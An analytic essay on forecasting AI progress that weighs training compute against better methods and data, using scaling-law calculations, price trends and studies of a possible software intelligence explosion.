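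A few inventions can therefore look like a steady stream of inventions. A developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year appears to improve its methods by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, even though its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×.

The evidence for this is weak at large scale. The biggest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude. Careful tuning might also have improved the large LSTMs' results. The researchers didn't test the effect of training data. Ho thinks that better data and gains that grow with compute are both important, though he isn't sure that either is enough to explain the measured progress. One of his examples for data is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's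 capabilities with 3% of the training compute, though the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Better data would also explain why models kept improving in 2025, when training compute grew little.

The answer matters most if spending stops growing. In the previous section's example, a capability that needs 10^33 FLOP with 2025 methods arrives in early 2033 if spending levels off in 2028 and methods keep improving 3× a year. If level spending slowed that improvement to 1.3× a year, the small-scale rate, the capability would arrive in 2039.

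### Compute's share of the best scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided the credit more directly. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted

log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

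The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after correcting for guessing. Using ten times the compute multiplies these odds by e^0.79, or 2.2, which raises a score of 50% to 69% and a score of 90% to 95%. The period term covers methods that all developers share, and the developer term covers what one company does better than others.

The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. The fit explains the rise as follows:

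| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

On this accounting, compute explains more than the whole rise, but that result uses Mertens and colleagues' figure of 10^27.6 FLOP (4 × 10^27) for GPT-4.5. They relied on one website's estimates for large proprietary models. Epoch AI's figures for the chips and training time imply about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 15 times less. With that number and the same fit, compute contributes 2.0 instead of 2.9, or 80% of the rise. With Epoch AI's lower estimate, based on test scores, compute contributes 60% of the rise. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, compute was still the main driver at the frontier.

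Methods matter much more for matching a score that somebody has already reached. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.4× a year, close to Ho's 3×. But the fit puts all of that gain before the middle period, so it doesn't support a steady yearly rate.

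In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the best score for a given amount of pre-training compute changes over time. Using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, they estimated an upper limit on scores from the earlier versions and tested it on the later ones. The limit remained fairly accurate on four of six tasks, but later models kept exceeding it in mathematical reasoning. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, so they would have missed most of that improvement.

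### The falling price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the prices users pay rather than the amount of compute developers use. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They then fitted a trend in the price of reaching a fixed score. For the best-value models, that price fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

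Cheaper hardware, more competition and better methods could each lower the price. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Anybody can download and run these models, so providers who sell access to the same one can't charge much more than it costs to run. They removed the effect of hardware by assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year. They attribute the remaining fall in price, about 3× a year, to better methods.

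| Yearly fall in price | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| The same, after hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All open-weight models, after hardware | 0.85× | 1.9× |

Competition seems to have mattered most in mathematics, where prices fell far faster across all models than across open-weight ones. In the last row, which covers every open-weight model rather than only the best value at each date, the price of a given science score did not clearly fall after adjusting for hardware. The intervals are also wide, and those for SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, include the possibility of no progress.

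The hardware correction is also rough. Providers' costs depend on chip rents, which had fallen sharply by October 2025, so part of the remaining 3× may come from cheaper chip-hours. The data stop just before rents began to rise. Although reaching a fixed score got cheaper, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and wrote more before answering.

### What ten times the compute does to a model's error

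A scaling law shows why each improvement at the frontier costs so much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the Chinchilla law:

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

L is the loss, C is the compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, so it always removes 30% of what is left:

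| Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Cut in loss from ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.291 | 1.991 | 0.087 |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.061 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.043 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.030 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.021 |

Increasing compute from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers the total loss by less than 2%. Halving the part of the loss above its floor takes 2^(1/0.155), or 87 times the compute, which is 2.8 years of growth at 5× a year.

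A cut of 0.030 in the loss has a large effect over a long passage because it applies to every token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lowering the loss by 0.030 typically raises that probability by about 3%. Over 100 tokens, the gains multiply to e^3, so the larger model gives the correct passage about 20 times the probability that the smaller one does.

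The average also doesn't show which tokens the model has become better at predicting. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a model that learns arithmetic may improve only on the few that require it. Long tasks then magnify small differences in reliability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 61%.

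### Will small models catch up?

*Meek Models* argues that diminishing returns will erode the advantage of the biggest spenders. Suppose two developers start with the same $1,000 training budget. One keeps it there and the other increases it 3.57× a year. Both get 1.4× as much computing per dollar each year and methods that are 2.8× as efficient. The follower's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92× a year and the leader's grows 14×. The leader pulls ahead at first, but as both get near the floor the gap in loss has to shrink. It is widest after

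ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

By that point it is 0.20, and after ten years it is 0.09. A flatter scaling law delays the peak. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after about nine years.

In this argument, both developers gain equally from better methods, but Gundlach's later work on Transformers and LSTMs suggests that small developers gain less. If the follower's methods improve only 1.3× a year, the gap peaks at 0.43 and is still 0.32 after ten years, so the leader keeps most of its advantage.

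The floor is also a limitation because it comes from predicting a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may teach models things that aren't in such text. They also note that a tiny difference in skill can decide a contest. Their data on MMLU-Pro are mixed. When they grouped models by price, the cheap ones gained on the best ones, but when they grouped them by number of parameters, the gap stayed the same or grew.

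### Progress since reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen 14 points a year among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. The trend for reasoning models, based on models up to June 2026, predicted a best score of about 166 for mid-September, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

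Growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster rise. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, about two years of progress at the old rate, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5. Grok 4 scored almost 8 points higher than Grok 3 with less than 10% more training compute. A forecaster who knew only these models' training compute would have expected little or no improvement.

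Compute may explain more of AI progress if we also count what models use to answer, because reasoning models use far more of it. Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this are limited, and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast anyway.

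The speed-up also does not appear clearly on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures by fitting curves to early data and checking how well they predicted later models. The index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics tests showed a clear acceleration. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, did not, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest.

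Small models have not closed the gap on this index either. In April 2024, Microsoft's phi-3-small, with 7.4 billion parameters, was 6 points behind the leader. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 13 points behind in August 2025, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was 17 points behind in April 2026. I don't think this refutes *Meek Models*, because a gap in index points can widen while a gap in loss narrows. But users care about what a model can do, and the leaders have pulled further ahead on that measure.

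Small models do catch up with earlier leading models. According to Ho, gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3. It scored 136.8, within a point of GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier and probably used hundreds of times as much compute.

### Should fast compute growth raise expectations?

Many readers took the compute trend OpenAI published in 2018 as a reason to expect very capable AI sooner. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised February 2019), Garfinkel pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. Such fast growth would also end sooner.

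Suppose some measure of capability rose by 10 points while compute grew 100-fold. That is 5 points for each factor of ten. If compute actually grew 10,000-fold, the gain was only 2.5 points for each factor of ten. A forecaster who expects money to run out after another 1,000-fold increase should then expect 7.5 more points instead of 15.

Garfinkel noted that people in other fields usually read rising inputs this way. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend more and more on research for the same number of new drugs. He allowed for an exception if some fixed amount of compute is enough for human-level AI, as the biological anchors assume, because faster growth in compute would then mean reaching that amount sooner. But he found it hard to make a convincing case for such a threshold.

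His reasoning was sound, and he was right that the growth could not last. It slowed from 11.5× to about 5× a year. He also expected progress to slow soon and disappoint people, barring major changes to the status quo. That didn't happen, mainly because the return on compute changed. Transformers made better use of large training runs than earlier designs did, and reasoning training later added gains that hardly depended on larger runs.

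By the same logic, if the largest training runs have grown more slowly since 2025 than the trend line suggests, while capability has risen faster, each operation has added more capability than forecasters assumed. When forecasters get new data on compute, they should therefore revise their estimate of the return on compute as well as their forecast date. They need data on capability to know whether the two revisions cancel out.

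### Compute as a limit on automated AI research

Forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion if the feedback in Davidson's model could sustain itself through better methods alone, with no new chips. Whether this can happen depends partly on the returns to research. Research makes methods more efficient, but ideas also get harder to find. Progress speeds up if each doubling of the total research effort to date more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if the gain is smaller.

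Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits this into two conditions. AI systems have to get more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and they also have to become able to do more kinds of research task. More copies of a weak system can't replace a strong one, because the tasks it can't do hold up the rest. A system that can do every task still needs enough chips to do them all. The returns must exceed 1 on both counts:

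| | Estimated returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations that varied all the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress, the same quantity that Ho and others can't estimate precisely, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

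Tadepalli's model includes only the compute for running automated researchers. It leaves out the compute for their experiments and for training new models, which is what the main dispute is about. Ho cites an engineer who worked on GPT-4.5 and says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas may look useless until somebody tries them at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, probably would have looked useless on a model like GPT-2.

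A rough calculation shows how tight this limit could be. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP a day. If testing an idea properly took 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute, OpenAI could test six ideas a day using all its chips. A million automated researchers could choose better ideas to test than people do, but they would still be limited to six a day.

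People who expect an explosion reply that researchers could look for improvements that work at any scale, or build better training data and reinforcement-learning tasks, which may not need huge experiments. Very good researchers might also predict large-scale results from small tests. Ho accepts that this is possible but suspects it is hard, since otherwise people would have found more such improvements already. He thinks faster progress in methods makes an explosion more likely, while the dependence on scale makes it less likely. On balance, he leans towards compute being a strong bottleneck, but he still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

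Coordination could be a limit as well as chips. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that millions of virtual researchers would have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because the company's total compute was growing quickly throughout. The most helpful experiment would hold a research team's compute fixed and measure how much automated help speeds up its work, but nobody has run it yet.

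### What a forecaster can infer from compute alone

A model's training compute gives only a rough idea of how well it will perform. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles, even among models from the same developer and period. For a model that their formula expects to score 50% on MMLU-Pro, that difference corresponds to a range of about 35% to 65%, before adding reasoning.

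Growth in compute is better evidence about the direction of progress than about its speed. If developers keep training with several times more compute each year, we can safely predict that models will improve, but not that they will improve at the previous rate. That rate more than doubled after September 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of training compute. Slower growth in compute would probably slow progress, perhaps by more than its direct effect, because some of the gains from better methods only appear at large scale.

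Compute is also a poor guide to how long a capability will stay expensive. If better methods cut the compute needed by 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in about two years. At Ho's rate of 10× a year, that drop will take only one year. A forecaster should follow the largest budgets to predict when the first company will reach a capability, but pay more attention to methods to predict when many people will be able to afford to train a model with it.
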